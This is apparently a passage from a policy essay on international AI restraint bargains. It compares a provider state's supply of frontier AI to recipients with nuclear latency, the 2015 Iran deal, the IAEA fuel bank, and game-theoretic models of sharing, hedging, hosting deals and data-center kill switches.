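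Enrichment gave North Korea what would be called breakout capacity in the AI case. A fallback would have been a large reserve of fuel oil, and it is hard to imagine the United States ending the agreement over that. The case is a good warning about secret breakout capacity and about promising benefits that take a decade to arrive, but it is much weaker evidence that a provider would panic over an open-weight model on a ministry's servers.

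### Laboratories, firms and neighbors

A hedge also employs people who may want it to grow. Engineers who adapt foreign models for the civil service would probably rather train their own, and the company that runs the national data center would be glad to build a second. Fuhrmann recounts that India's prime minister Lal Bahadur Shastri reluctantly agreed to a nuclear explosives project after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy program, had been pressing for it.

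Japan's nuclear industry, which depended on imported fuel, pushed in the opposite direction. These groups' positions seem to depend on where their income comes from. An AI company that could import the chips it needed only while its government kept the bargain would have a strong reason to lobby for compliance, while a laboratory funded entirely by the defense ministry would have much less reason to do so.

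Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, found that latency makes states more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, but also more likely to abandon a weapons program, because they could restart it more easily. Some states that already train advanced models might refuse restraint unless they could keep the means to resume.

Neighbors may also copy a hedge. Whitlark and Mehta point to Saudi Arabia, which showed interest in nuclear latency after the 2015 agreement left Iran with enrichment technology. The Saudis had reason to fear this, since Iran was a rival and enrichment is a step toward a bomb. A fallback for running existing models gives neighbors much less to fear. They might copy it anyway because they have the same provider and the same worries, and the provider would then lose some leverage over all of them. A large training cluster would be more likely to start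 a race, particularly if neighbors expected frontier AI to bring a military advantage.

### How many latent states built the bomb

Whitlark and Mehta count 32 countries that have had an operating enrichment or reprocessing plant at some time:

| History | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Never had a nuclear weapons program | 5 |
| Had a weapons program at some point but never acquired weapons | 17 |
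| Acquired nuclear weapons | 10 |

More than two-thirds of these countries never acquired nuclear weapons, which is the usual reply to the fear that latency leads to the bomb. RSIS makes a similar point about Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which all enrich uranium under international inspection and, in its view, do not intend to build weapons. But 27 of the 32 countries in the table had a weapons program at some point. Whitlark and Mehta find that security concerns such as lasting rivalries explain why states became latent better than energy needs do.

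We can't infer from these numbers how likely a hedge is to turn into a breach. Several of the states that acquired weapons built their first plants to make them, so latency was a stage in their weapons programs and not a cause of them. Others started programs before the NPT existed and had promised nothing. The relevant group would be states that sincerely accepted restraint, kept a hedge and later changed their minds. That group is much smaller, and scholars would disagree about which countries belong in it.

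Researchers have also tested whether latency makes a country safer, and their early results conflicted. Fuhrmann and a colleague found that from 1945 to 2000, a latent state was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a military dispute than a comparable state without latency. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The results may differ partly because the first analysis included threats and shows of force, while the second looked at violent disputes.

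### When latency brings security and when it invites attack

Fuhrmann's later work offers a way to reconcile these results. He argues that a state without nuclear weapons can use its latency to deter others. It can threaten to build a bomb if they attack or arm themselves, or to build one and use it. It can also leave them unsure whether it already has one. In 1977, for example, a Yugoslav general announced that an attack would lead his country to produce nuclear weapons, and added that whether this happened "depends least of all on Yugoslavia".

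Such threats have serious weaknesses. The punishment comes late, so an attacker may hope to win the war or destroy the plants first. Building a bomb is also expensive and may bring sanctions, so an attacker may not believe the threat. And trying to look dangerous can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. According to a database that Fuhrmann compiled with Sarah Kreps, governments seriously considered striking another country's nuclear plants in 18 cases between 1942 and 2000.

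He concludes that latent deterrence has a reasonable chance of working only if other states know that the country can make bomb material and the dispute matters enough to the country to make its threat believable. In most cases, the country must also convince them that it won't build a bomb if they leave it alone. If they expect it to arm regardless, they gain nothing by holding back and may strike early.

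In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk about the book, Fuhrmann (2024) describes how he tested this. He and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He then compared how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them became latent. He separated states racing to build a bomb from those only keeping the option open.

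For states that showed restraint, rivals' votes at the United Nations became 8 to 12 percent more similar, an effect that lasted at least six years, while for states racing to build a bomb they became 10 to 32 percent less similar. Restrained latent states also had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The racing states faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack. UN voting is an indirect measure of influence, but the pattern is consistent across outcomes.

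The main difficulty is deciding which states are restrained. Fuhrmann classified them by what they were doing, but deterrence depends on what other governments believe. He acknowledges that the two can differ widely, and that even Israeli officials have disagreed about Iran's intentions. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026), he names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as especially well placed to benefit from latency, partly because few foreign observers think they are building a bomb. All three are close allies of the United States, so they began with a good deal of trust. A recipient that the provider already distrusted would find it much harder to offer reassurance.

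Fuhrmann's results suggest that in a restraint bargain, the provider's reaction will depend on what the recipient seems to intend as well as on what it owns. A fallback that only runs existing models is too far from frontier training to frighten many rivals, but for the same reason it would do little to deter them. Large training clusters might deter rivals, but would also give them a reason to act first.

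Data centers may be more tempting targets than nuclear plants in one respect. Fuhrmann notes that attackers hesitate to bomb an operating nuclear site because they might spread radioactive material, and a data center contains none. But a provider worried about a recipient's breakout capacity could instead refuse to sell it the next year's chips, which is milder than an air strike. A recipient that had wanted the capacity only as insurance would probably see that refusal as a good reason to expand it.

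## How a fallback can hold the bargain together

A provider can also break a restraint bargain, and the better the bargain works, the less the provider loses by breaking it. At the start, the recipient has a frontier program or could begin one, and the provider supplies models and chips to dissuade it from building frontier models itself. Ten years later, the recipient's researchers have moved abroad or changed jobs, and its training clusters are obsolete. The provider is still paying for the benefits, but if it stopped supplying them, the recipient could do little in response.

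Political scientists call this a commitment problem. One side wants to make a lasting promise, but everyone can see that it will later have a reason to break that promise. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, uses this problem to explain why some states build nuclear weapons even though a rival would offer them concessions not to. A state that expects to lose the ability to build weapons also expects its rival to withdraw the concessions once that happens, so it builds while it can. A recipient of AI benefits would refuse to sign if it reasoned this way.

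A fallback reduces the harm to a recipient if the provider breaks its promise, so the recipient needs less trust to sign. Breakout capacity gives the provider a reason to keep that promise, because the recipient could return to frontier development if the provider broke it.

### How a fallback makes signing easier

Take a state whose own frontier program would be worth 20 a year to it after costs. The provider's AI would be worth 50 a year, but the state has to give up its program to get it, and would then have nothing in any year when the provider withheld the service. Let q be the share of future years in which the state expects the provider to deliver. It signs if

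50 × q > 20

which means that it must expect delivery in more than 40 percent of years. Now add a fallback that costs 6 a year and recovers 40 percent of the loss. The state gets 44 in a year with the service and 14 in a year without it, so it signs if

44 × q + 14 × (1 − q) > 20

and this is true whenever q is above 20 percent. With these invented numbers, the fallback halves the confidence that the state needs to have in the provider. A provider that wants cautious states to sign therefore has a reason to tolerate fallbacks, even though they also reduce the penalty for cheating. (A state with no real prospect of a frontier program gives up nothing by signing, so it needs no such encouragement.)

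A fallback limits what the provider can extract by threatening a cutoff, but it gives the provider little reason to deliver. A provider that only wants to save money can still stop the service. To discourage that, the recipient has to be able to do something the provider would dislike.

### A race that the laggard can rejoin

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a working draft marked as preliminary, model a bargain in which the recipient can. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each have a stock of AI knowledge, which the model counts in discoveries. The number of discoveries between them is the gap. In each period:

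1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It also has a chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
3. Any discovery that goes beyond what either state knew may turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows in advance how far away it is. The winner collects a prize in every later period, and the loser pays a cost.
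4. The state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Ordinary discoveries are useful too. The leader keeps the whole value of a discovery that only it knows about, but splits that value with the other state if both know about it.

The states may race, or they can strike a deal in which the laggard does no research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap never changes. The leader is sure to win, while the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology. Both also suffer fewer accidents because only one does research. No court enforces the deal, but if the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, they go back to racing for good.

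In the published example, a research effort has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The discount factor is 0.95, so a payoff counts for 5 percent less with each period of delay. The table shows the choices Stafford and Trager report for each state, and the odds in the second column follow from their rules.

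| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | Races | Would share |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Accepts the deal | Shares |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | Would accept | Stops sharing |

A deal is possible only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader isn't worried enough to keep compensating the laggard for restraint.

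A leader that keeps one discovery to itself gains an extra 0.45 in every later period, or about 8.6 in present value. If this restarts the race against a distant laggard, the laggard's accidents will lower the leader's payoff by less than 3 on average. A leader certain to win would therefore stop sharing. The leader keeps sharing only because it might lose, which would leave it 5 worse off in every period after the race ends.

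Surprisingly, lower stakes can make cooperation harder. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap, because the laggard would willingly give up the race but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share. In this model, the provider keeps its side of the bargain because the recipient can resume development.

### Why payments unravel

The leader could instead pay the laggard in cash and share nothing. The gap would then widen with each discovery, until the laggard was so far behind that it wouldn't race even if the payments stopped.

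Suppose that happens at a gap of six. The leader can then stop paying without consequences. At a gap of five, the laggard knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it does better by racing now, while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and sees no point in paying at five, so the laggard should start racing at four. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two states never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap stays the same.

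Payments may not unravel if discoveries are rare, because even the last stage before the leader stops paying may last so long that the laggard is content to wait. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payment works. An unexpected event is also less likely to restart the race under payment, because the laggard has fallen too far behind to rejoin it. Sharing succeeds where payment fails mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is probably a long way off. AI meets the first condition in 2026, but forecasters disagree widely about the second.

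A footnote in the discussion of payments mentions another way to compensate the laggard, by letting it use the technology without learning how it works, "e.g. through an API". An API lets customers send requests to software on someone else's servers. Most proposals for sharing access to AI would work like this.

The draft doesn't analyze remote access separately, but we can infer that it would often break down in the same way as payment. A ministry that uses the provider's best model every day doesn't learn how to train one. The gap in frontier skill would widen, and the provider would lose its reason to continue the service. If so, the benefits that give a provider the most leverage are the ones a recipient has least reason to expect to last. Benefits that teach skills, such as training for engineers, would be more likely to last, but a provider worried about defection is reluctant to offer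 them.

Remote access differs from cash in some ways, however. A recipient can learn something by distilling a model's outputs, and its engineers can use a good model to help with their own research. The provider may also earn money from the service, which would give it a reason unrelated to restraint to continue. As long as other developers publish strong open-weight models, a recipient doesn't fall steadily further behind in the AI it can use, though it may still forget how to build its own.

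### Why concessions can last

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model that has no race. One state can build nuclear weapons, and another would rather offer it concessions than let it do so. They bargain repeatedly with no fixed end, so a promise is credible only if both sides will still want to keep it later.

A simplified example shows why they might. Two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. Without nuclear weapons, the weaker one would get 30. With them it could demand 60, but the program would cost it the equivalent of 10 a year, leaving 50. The stronger state can offer it 52 not to build. The weaker one accepts because 52 is more than 50, and the stronger one keeps 48 instead of 40, so they share the 10 that the program would have cost.

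If the stronger state goes back to offering 30 the following year, the weaker one starts to build. The stronger state therefore keeps making concessions for as long as the weaker one is able to build. If the weaker state dismantled everything and could never rebuild, nothing would stop the stronger one from cutting its offer to 30 for good.

Building has to be neither too cheap nor too expensive. At a cost of 35 a year, building would leave the weaker state with 25, so its threat to build is empty and wins no concession. At a cost of 1, the weaker state would have to receive at least 59, and the stronger state would gain almost nothing from making the concession. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on an international-relations blog, points out a surprising result, that a state may be better off if weapons are harder to build. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening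 Proliferation*, also describes a "Goldilocks principle" for bargaining with nuclear latency. A state with very little capability cannot make a credible threat, while a state that could build a bomb within a month will struggle to convince others that it won't.

Volpe reports that American intelligence noticed in 1975 that several allies had sought concessions by hinting that they might acquire nuclear weapons. He gives Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea as examples.

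The stronger state could also attack instead of making concessions. In the example, it would keep 70 a year if its rival had no weapons and 40 if it did. If its losses from attacking were equivalent to less than 30 a year, it would rather attack than let its rival finish a bomb. The weaker state knows this and doesn't build. In Spaniel's model, a believable threat of this kind therefore removes the concessions without any fighting. Duck of Minerva notes that the version it discusses leaves out secret and underground programs. When those are possible, the stronger state may misjudge how close its rival is to a bomb, and the threat may not be enough to prevent a war.

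The blog post lists Libya among the successful agreements of this kind. Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003, and in 2011 American and allied aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. They intervened because of a civil war, not because of the nuclear program, which had never come close to a bomb. Even so, other governments could easily conclude that a state that disarms has no way to make its partners keep their promises.

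### The 2015 Iran deal

Iran is a harder test of the theory because it deliberately kept considerable capacity and its main counterpart then broke the agreement. In the text reproduced in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons. But it had refused for years to give up enrichment, and the deal let it continue enriching uranium on a small scale.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015), Iran had to reduce its installed centrifuges to 6,104 for ten years and could use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It didn't have to destroy the rest. The Center reports that by January 2016 Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and put them in storage under IAEA monitoring. A summary from Senator Manchin's office adds that Iran would cut its enriched uranium from 10,000 kilograms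 to 300 and enrich to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

In theory, that capacity should have protected the deal, because the United States knew Iran could expand its program again if sanctions returned. The table shows what happened.

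| Date | What the United States or its partners did | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Lifted nuclear sanctions | Completed the required cuts |
| May 2018 | The United States left and reimposed sanctions | Kept to the limits for about a year |
| July 2019 to April 2021 | The United States kept the sanctions in place | Exceeded the limits step by step, reaching 60 percent enrichment |
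| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, bombed nuclear sites | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |
| February 2026 | Both attacked again, two days after a round of talks | Continued to keep inspectors out of its enrichment sites |
| June 2026 | The United States agreed to waive sanctions | Agreed to dilute its enriched uranium |

Iran's retained capacity made the deal possible but did not keep the United States in it. The Trump administration thought that sanctions would force Iran to accept stricter terms, so it had little fear of Iran's response. It also objected to the capacity itself, which was supposed to hold the agreement together but gave the deal's opponents one of their best arguments for ending it. When President Trump announced the withdrawal, he complained that the deal let Iran continue to enrich uranium and in time reach the brink of a bomb.

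The threat to resume was real, though. Iran began with small steps that it described as reversible, apparently hoping that European governments would find a way around the sanctions. In February 2021 it ended the deal's additional inspections and closed its centrifuge workshops to the IAEA. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) reports that by November 2024, larger stocks and more advanced centrifuges enabled Iran to make more weapon-grade uranium than it could have three months earlier.

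Iran was still willing to use this in bargaining. World Nuclear News' *Iran signals willingness to halt stockpile expansion, Grossi says* reported that inspectors saw Iran preparing that same month to stop adding to its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's board censured Iran days later, and Iran increased production instead.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had about 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium when the first attacks began in June 2025, more than 30 times the old limit. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 percent, and enriching it further to weapons grade takes relatively little work.

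The attacks badly damaged the plants. Late in 2025 Iranian officials said the country was no longer enriching uranium. But according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the uranium already enriched to 60 percent had probably survived, though inspectors have been unable to check. At the end of October 2026, EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* reported that the agency still couldn't establish how much there was or where it was.

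Iran's capacity therefore didn't bring back the benefits it had lost in 2018, and it helped provoke two rounds of attacks. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, partly blames how Iran presented that capacity. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, he recalls that Iran boasted of having everything it needed for a bomb and then expected others to believe it would never build one. He doesn't endorse the American and Israeli claims that a breakout was imminent. His account fits Fuhrmann's finding that latency helps states that can reassure their rivals and endangers those that can't.

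The United States had not reassured Iran either. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) uses the Iranian negotiations to argue that a threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it. Iran had complied until 2018 and lost its sanctions relief anyway. Its negotiators met the Americans in Geneva on February 26, 2026, and the attack came two days later. After that, an Iranian official would have found it hard to argue that giving up the remaining uranium would make the country safer.

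The agreement of June 2026 has the same weakness. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States would waive its sanctions but not permanently end them, while Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium. Washington could reimpose the sanctions with a signature, but Iran would need working centrifuges and considerable time to enrich the uranium again. The two governments left the rest of the nuclear program to two months of further talks, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026).

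Those talks ran well past two months. In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), repeated an Al Arabiya report that the two sides might soon agree to limit Iranian enrichment to 3.67 percent, the same limit as in 2015. The report relies on anonymous sources and deserves caution. If it is correct, the United States is still prepared to offer something for restraint in a technology that Iran has not permanently lost.

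Iran is a poor guide to how a provider would treat a friendly recipient. Japan has kept far more bomb material than Iran ever had, and the United States has not even withdrawn its consent to reprocessing. But Iran's case is evidence against the simple claim that a recipient can make a bargain safe by keeping the means to leave it. Keeping those means protects the bargain only if the provider fears that the recipient will resume development, and has no easier way to prevent this than keeping its promise.

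### Recipients that are too far behind

Most states that might accept an AI restraint bargain are much further behind than the laggard at a gap of 2. A serious frontier project might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a provider that knows this has no reason to fear a race with them. Stafford and Trager call one version of this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If ordinary AI discoveries aren't worth much on their own, a state that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are worth a lot, it keeps doing research but can't catch up, and the leader may prefer to let it try rather than share. A distant laggard can still get a deal if its accidents would do the leader enough harm. For AI, the provider would have to fear the recipient's careless experiments more than its competition.

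Weak states have sometimes benefited from the leverage of stronger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 that the NPT should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology, but their draft offered other countries little in return. Some countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the treaty to guarantee access to peaceful nuclear technology for every member, including countries that could never have built a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite this as an example of their model, though they acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango rejects the idea that the treaty was meant to trade technology for restraint. An AI agreement might work similarly if a few capable states insisted on good terms and everyone received them.

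The model has only two players, and it is hard to say how adding more would change the result. A provider with 40 recipients could break its promise to a small one and lose little if that state resumed development. But the other 39 would see this, and the more capable among them might start preparing to leave. A rival outside the agreement would also weaken the bargain. If China were racing the United States regardless, an American provider would gain less from a third country's restraint and have less reason to offer benefits in exchange for it.

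### When nobody knows the gap

In the basic model, each state knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is and sees everything the other does. Real governments lack such complete information, so the draft relaxes this assumption in two extensions.

In one model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it gets no benefit from discoveries while it hides them, and an accident would reveal the research. For some parameter values, the laggard does better by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. For others, especially when the breakthrough is distant or accidents are very harmful, the laggard does better by being honest, even though nobody can inspect it.

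In the other extension, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made any discoveries, so the leader promises to share one at regular intervals. A deal can still work, but it may collapse by accident. If a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share, the laggard can't tell this from a broken promise.

Monitoring would still help a great deal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies that agree to go slowly and enforce the agreement by threatening to race. If a company breaks the agreement and its rival detects this after a time L, the lead it has gained is

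L × (1 − g)

where g is the agreed speed as a fraction of full speed. With an agreed speed of one half and a year's delay, the cheat is six months ahead by the time its rival reacts, and the rival can't take that lead away. The paper suggests that an independent evaluator working inside the companies could shorten the delay. In a restraint bargain, both sides would need something similar. The provider has to know whether the recipient is secretly training models, and the recipient has to know how far ahead the provider has moved, because its threat to resume development is worth less every month that the gap grows.

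## Terms that could reduce the need to hedge

A provider worried about its recipients' reserves can try to forbid them, but it can also change the terms of the bargain so that recipients need them less. A recipient may keep reserves because it fears an undeserved cutoff, because it fears that the provider will exploit its dependence, or because it wants a way back to frontier development if circumstances change. Most proposed remedies address undeserved cutoffs or exploitation, and few help a state that wants to be able to leave.

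### The nuclear fuel bank

The IAEA keeps 90 tons of low-enriched uranium at a metals plant in eastern Kazakhstan for member states whose fuel supply fails. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, called for supply guarantees so that fewer countries would want enrichment or reprocessing plants. About a dozen proposals followed, according to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the agency's work on such guarantees. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank if others would add $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates did so, and the bank in Kazakhstan opened in December 2019.

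The IAEA will sell fuel to a state only if:

1. exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a power plant, and the state can't get fuel from the market, another government or anywhere else;
2. the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens its declared nuclear material to inspection;
3. the agency's latest report found no diversion of that material, and its board isn't considering any safeguards problem in that state;
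4. the state pays the full cost of restocking the bank.

The buyer may use the uranium only as power-reactor fuel, and needs the agency's permission to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

These terms suit a state that has kept its promises and loses its supply because of someone else's politics. They are much less useful to a state facing a false accusation. If the accusation reached the IAEA's board, the state would be ineligible while the board considered it, which is probably when it would most need the fuel.

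The bank is also tiny. Rauf puts its contents at three reactor reloads, while the market supplies more than 380 a year, so it holds at most about three days of world demand. It could keep one or two reactors running if their supply were cut off, but it would have made almost no difference in 1974, when the United States left 45 foreign requests for enrichment without firm contracts.

Other governments can still obstruct the bank's sales. Some supplier states wanted the agency to ask their consent before it passed on uranium they had sold to the bank. The agency's staff objected because a supplier could then have blocked the sales the bank exists to make. Kazakhstan is also landlocked, and the rail route to the nearest seaport runs several thousand kilometers, mostly through Russia. The agency signed a transit agreement with Russia's state nuclear company in 2015, but that might not reassure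 a customer on bad terms with Moscow.

No state had asked for fuel from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank since it opened, according to the operator of the plant that stores it, quoted in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. An emergency reserve can be worth having even if nobody uses it, but there is no good evidence that any state gave up enrichment because of this one. The United Arab Emirates made the clearest renunciation in a 2009 agreement with the United States, a year before the IAEA's board approved the bank. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Saudi Arabia said in 2008 that it would buy its fuel on the international market. But by 2023, when the bank had been open for more than three years, the Saudi energy minister was planning for the "entire nuclear fuel cycle".

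A supply guarantee doesn't address Saudi Arabia's reasons for wanting enrichment. The country hopes to sell fuel made from its own uranium, and its crown prince said in 2018 that it would build a bomb if Iran did. Most other states never wanted an enrichment plant. Rajaraman, in *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise*, points out that a plant may need a dozen reactors to use its output, while a fuel bank's likely customers need only one or two. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) argues that most countries are satisfied with the market, so fuel guarantees are "largely a solution to a problem they do not face".

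The bank also doesn't require restraint from its customers. When it was approved, the board and member states stressed that it would not limit anyone's choice of fuel-cycle technology. According to Rajaraman, this mattered to developing countries because they suspected that a fuel bank would become a way of pressing them to give up their right to enrich. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* reports that the United States had moved in the same direction when it dropped the idea that countries joining its fuel partnership should forgo their own plants. A guarantee that many states will accept may therefore be one that requires nothing in return.

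### What an AI reserve would hold

Low-enriched uranium doesn't deteriorate in storage, so the fuel that reached Kazakhstan in 2019 is as useful now as it was then. AI is much harder to store. A country can fill a gas reservoir before winter, as Leicht observes in *Datacenter Delusions*, but it can't stockpile a model's answers, so an interruption in access causes harm immediately.

A reserve could hold model weights. The weights would not degrade in storage, but developers would have to deposit a new model every few months. At the current pace of progress, a model deposited in January would probably be worse by December than one anybody could download.

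The custodian could instead hold chips, but someone would have to power, maintain and replace them. It might cover some of that cost by renting the chips out and reclaiming them in an emergency, though the renters would then need their own fallback. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes internationally governed pools of compute, but as a means of enforcement, with states losing access for serious or repeated violations. Such a pool would do little to reassure a state that feared a false accusation.

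A third possibility is standby contracts with other suppliers. Leicht sorts the risks an AI importer faces by severity. An importer can resist rising prices by using software that works with more than one model. Having suppliers in several countries can help if exporters divert scarce computing capacity to their own customers. He thinks no country can fully escape the risk of a complete cutoff at a tolerable cost.

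An AI reserve would also have to meet many claims at once. The June 2026 order cut off every foreign customer on the same evening, and a reserve big enough for three of 40 recipients would have left 37 with nothing. If the reserve held American models, Washington would have to promise not to use the export-control power it claimed that month, because it could otherwise block the reserve along with the original service.

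### Access and suspension terms in writing

An agreement that limits the provider's discretion would be much cheaper. In a paper on sovereign AI, Chatham House advises middle powers that align with the United States or China to get written terms where they can, covering each side's obligations, guarantees of access, control over data, and the conditions for suspending the arrangement. It calls this "informed dependence". It also advises these states to keep enough technical capacity at home to integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign systems, so that they have other options if the terms get worse. For states that prefer to use several suppliers, it recommends setting aside money for a switch and negotiating alternative partnerships in advance.

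A notice period could be especially valuable. If the provider must give 90 days' warning and a tax office needs 60 days to move its work to an open-weight model, the office can wait for the warning instead of paying to keep the replacement running all year. It still needs access to machines, because it couldn't build a data center in 90 days, but those machines can do other work until then. The drawback is that a recipient that had cheated would keep the service for three more months, which is a minor problem if its breakout time is several years but a serious one if it is six months.

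The provider would almost certainly want an exception for emergencies. The US government presented the June order as an urgent response to a security threat, so any such exception would have covered it. The agreement could require the provider to show its evidence to an independent panel within a few days and restore access if the panel wasn't convinced. But a panel can't make a government obey it, and the June order came only ten days after the president had ruled out mandatory licensing.

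Even unenforceable terms have some value, because they make it easier to tell when the provider has broken its word. A provider with 40 recipients might hesitate to break a published rule against one of them when the other 39 also rely on it. Written terms therefore reduce the fear of an arbitrary cutoff, but only as far as the recipient believes the provider cares about its reputation.

### Hosting the provider's data centers

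A recipient may trust a provider more if the provider would lose something by cutting it off. A month before the June order, Leicht proposed in *Cut Off* that American allies offer cheap electricity to American companies that build data centers on their soil. In return, the companies would sign contracts guaranteeing permanent access to frontier models. If a company broke the contract, the host would turn off the power, leaving the company's expensive data center idle. If Washington ordered the cutoff, Leicht expects that American companies with foreign investments to protect would lobby against it.

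A hypothetical example shows how much leverage a host could buy. If it sold power to a one-gigawatt data center at $30 a megawatt-hour below the usual price, the discount would cost it about $260 million a year, while the company would have close to $40 billion at stake. But the company can weigh that risk too. If it saw a 2 percent chance each year of losing the whole site in a political dispute, its expected loss would be $800 million a year, about three times the discount. Leicht acknowledges that the incentive would have to match the risk, and he is optimistic that companies in a hurry for compute would accept a deal.

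The main weakness is that the company would bear the loss while the government made the decision. In the bargaining model described earlier, a coercer gets half the difference between its target's loss and its own. If the target would lose 100 and the coercer 20, the coercer gets 40. If the company would also lose 40 on a foreign data center, and officials counted all of that as their own loss, the concession would fall to 20. If they counted only a quarter of it, the concession would fall only to 35. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes the June order as the administration using export controls to settle a dispute with Anthropic, which doesn't suggest that officials gave the company's losses much weight.

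The United Arab Emirates has come closest to trying this. According to Chatham House, the country used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project, and to gain access to advanced models. It apparently still waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6, like OpenAI's other foreign customers, but a delay that short is only weak evidence against hosting deals.

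Countries with less capital and more expensive electricity would find it harder to get such terms. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that they could also offer public data or preferential treatment. Even then, they may not be attractive customers. Leicht notes that serving each extra user of a frontier model uses a lot of scarce compute, so a large market gives a country less bargaining power than it would with ordinary software. Developers also worry that thieves could steal model weights from a poorly protected foreign site.

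Hosting has a further drawback for a restraint bargain. A one-gigawatt site holds roughly half a million modern chips, and in an extreme crisis the host could seize them. Leicht calls this strategic suicide in normal times, because nobody would sell the host any more chips. But a state that had already decided to abandon restraint might seize the chips anyway. The investment that makes the provider's promise more believable would then give the recipient some of the breakout capacity the bargain was meant to prevent.

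### A switch on American data centers

An essay from the research group Forethought on how middle powers can avoid being "trounced" takes mutual exposure much further. It imagines a deal in which allies keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in return for continued access to frontier AI. Once the United States had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it might no longer need the allies and could drop its side of the deal. The essay therefore suggests that allies demand "kill switches" on American data centers, so that they could destroy the centers if the United States withdrew access. It also mentions putting data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as space. It presents these as late measures, for a time when governments have grasped how much is at stake.

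Such a switch would address the provider's commitment problem directly, because the recipient's threat would no longer fade as its own AI fell behind. It would also be extremely dangerous. Suppose 40 allies each held a switch, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of using it by mistake or losing control of it to hackers. The chance of at least one such failure would be about 4 percent a year and 33 percent over ten years. Requiring several allies to act together would greatly reduce that risk, but it would also make a small ally's threat much less believable.

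Most disputes would be far too small to make an ally's threat to destroy American data centers credible. No government would carry it out over a nineteen-day cutoff, especially when its own hospitals might run on those data centers. In a serious crisis, the United States would have a strong reason to disable the switches before breaking its promise, and allies who noticed the attempt might have only hours to decide whether to use them. A rival of the United States might also trick an ally into destroying the data centers instead of attacking them itself.

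Allies can instead threaten to withhold supplies, a step they could reverse if the dispute turned out to be a misunderstanding. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj summarizes Judith Dada's proposal, made in The Economist after the June cutoff. Middle powers would bargain together, using Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. guywj warns that such a coalition would be politically difficult to build. Most small recipients would also have nothing to contribute to it.

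### Escrow and outright delivery

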